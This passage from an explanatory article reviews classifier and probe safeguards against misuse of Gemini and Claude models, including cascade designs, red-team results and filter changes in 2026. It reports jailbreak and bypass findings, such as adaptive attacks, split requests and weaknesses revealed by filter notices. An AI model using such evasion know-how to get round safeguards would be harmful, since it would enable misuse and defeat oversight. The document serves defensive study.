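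Google DeepMind had less encouraging results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage, as it can with perplexity, so their new designs use maximums or short windows instead.

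Those designs largely solved the problem of length, but other unfamiliar inputs, including jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, remained difficult. Good results across different kinds of input also required varied training data. The probes did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A probe may have access to all the information the chatbot extracts from an exchange, but it learns from examples which parts matter, so, like any other classifier, it can fail to generalize.

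Google also used a cascade, in which a probe allowed prompts with low scores, blocked those with high scores, and sent the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. In a separate result, a cascade of this kind did better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

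### How the final system performed

In Anthropic's final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares the four designs, with compute shown relative to the old design and refusal rates taken from real traffic.

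| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

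The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system costs about 2.5% as much to run as the single exchange classifier, and 3.5% as much as the old design. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calculates that this is 87% lower than the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but the 0.38% figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's own version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the false refusal rate would be lower than 0.05%. The rate could be much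 higher for scientists, given the probe's results on harmless scientific questions.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four, but at the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 1.7 on average, so finding one is unsurprising even if the probe added no robustness.

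Pooling the three designs that read the whole exchange gives a better test of the original diagnosis. Together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If all the designs were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the new ones would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that robustness improved, but it doesn't show why, because Anthropic also changed the underlying models over the same period. For the last two designs, it also replaced four of the eight questions and offered larger rewards for universal jailbreaks.

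Later attacks have been more successful, and Zhu and colleagues report that an automated one got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers in most attempts.

### Misuse filters in commercial models in 2026

The classifiers of January 2026 guarded against a narrow set of questions about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry in general, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a few questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because newer models could do more real scientific work. Its *System Card* (2026) lists one more filtered subject, work that would speed up frontier AI development.

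When one of these filters detects its subject, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice. A false alarm therefore has a small effect, as it does in the first stage of a cascade, where it uses a little computing time. The user still gets an answer from a good model, so Anthropic could set the filters to react much more readily than if every alarm meant a refusal. The filters affected just under 5% of sessions. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous.

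Sorting requests by subject is easier than sorting them by harm, since the filter does not have to tell vaccine research from weapons research. The method withholds only the stronger model's additional abilities, so it still relies on the weaker model's own safeguards. The notice also shows an attacker which prompts the filter caught.

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours testing the cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Another tester sent single-message harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Within days, the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported had led to the model's suspension.

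Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that work across many requests. A classifier that reads one exchange can piece together a request that an attacker has split up within that exchange, but not one spread over several conversations. This limitation is similar to the one originally identified in the separate classifiers.

The broad filters caused many false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August. Anthropic kept the blocks for dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where it still preferred turning away legitimate researchers to relying on a filter to recognize dangerous requests.

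By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. In the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he writes that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the pause had delayed some launches.
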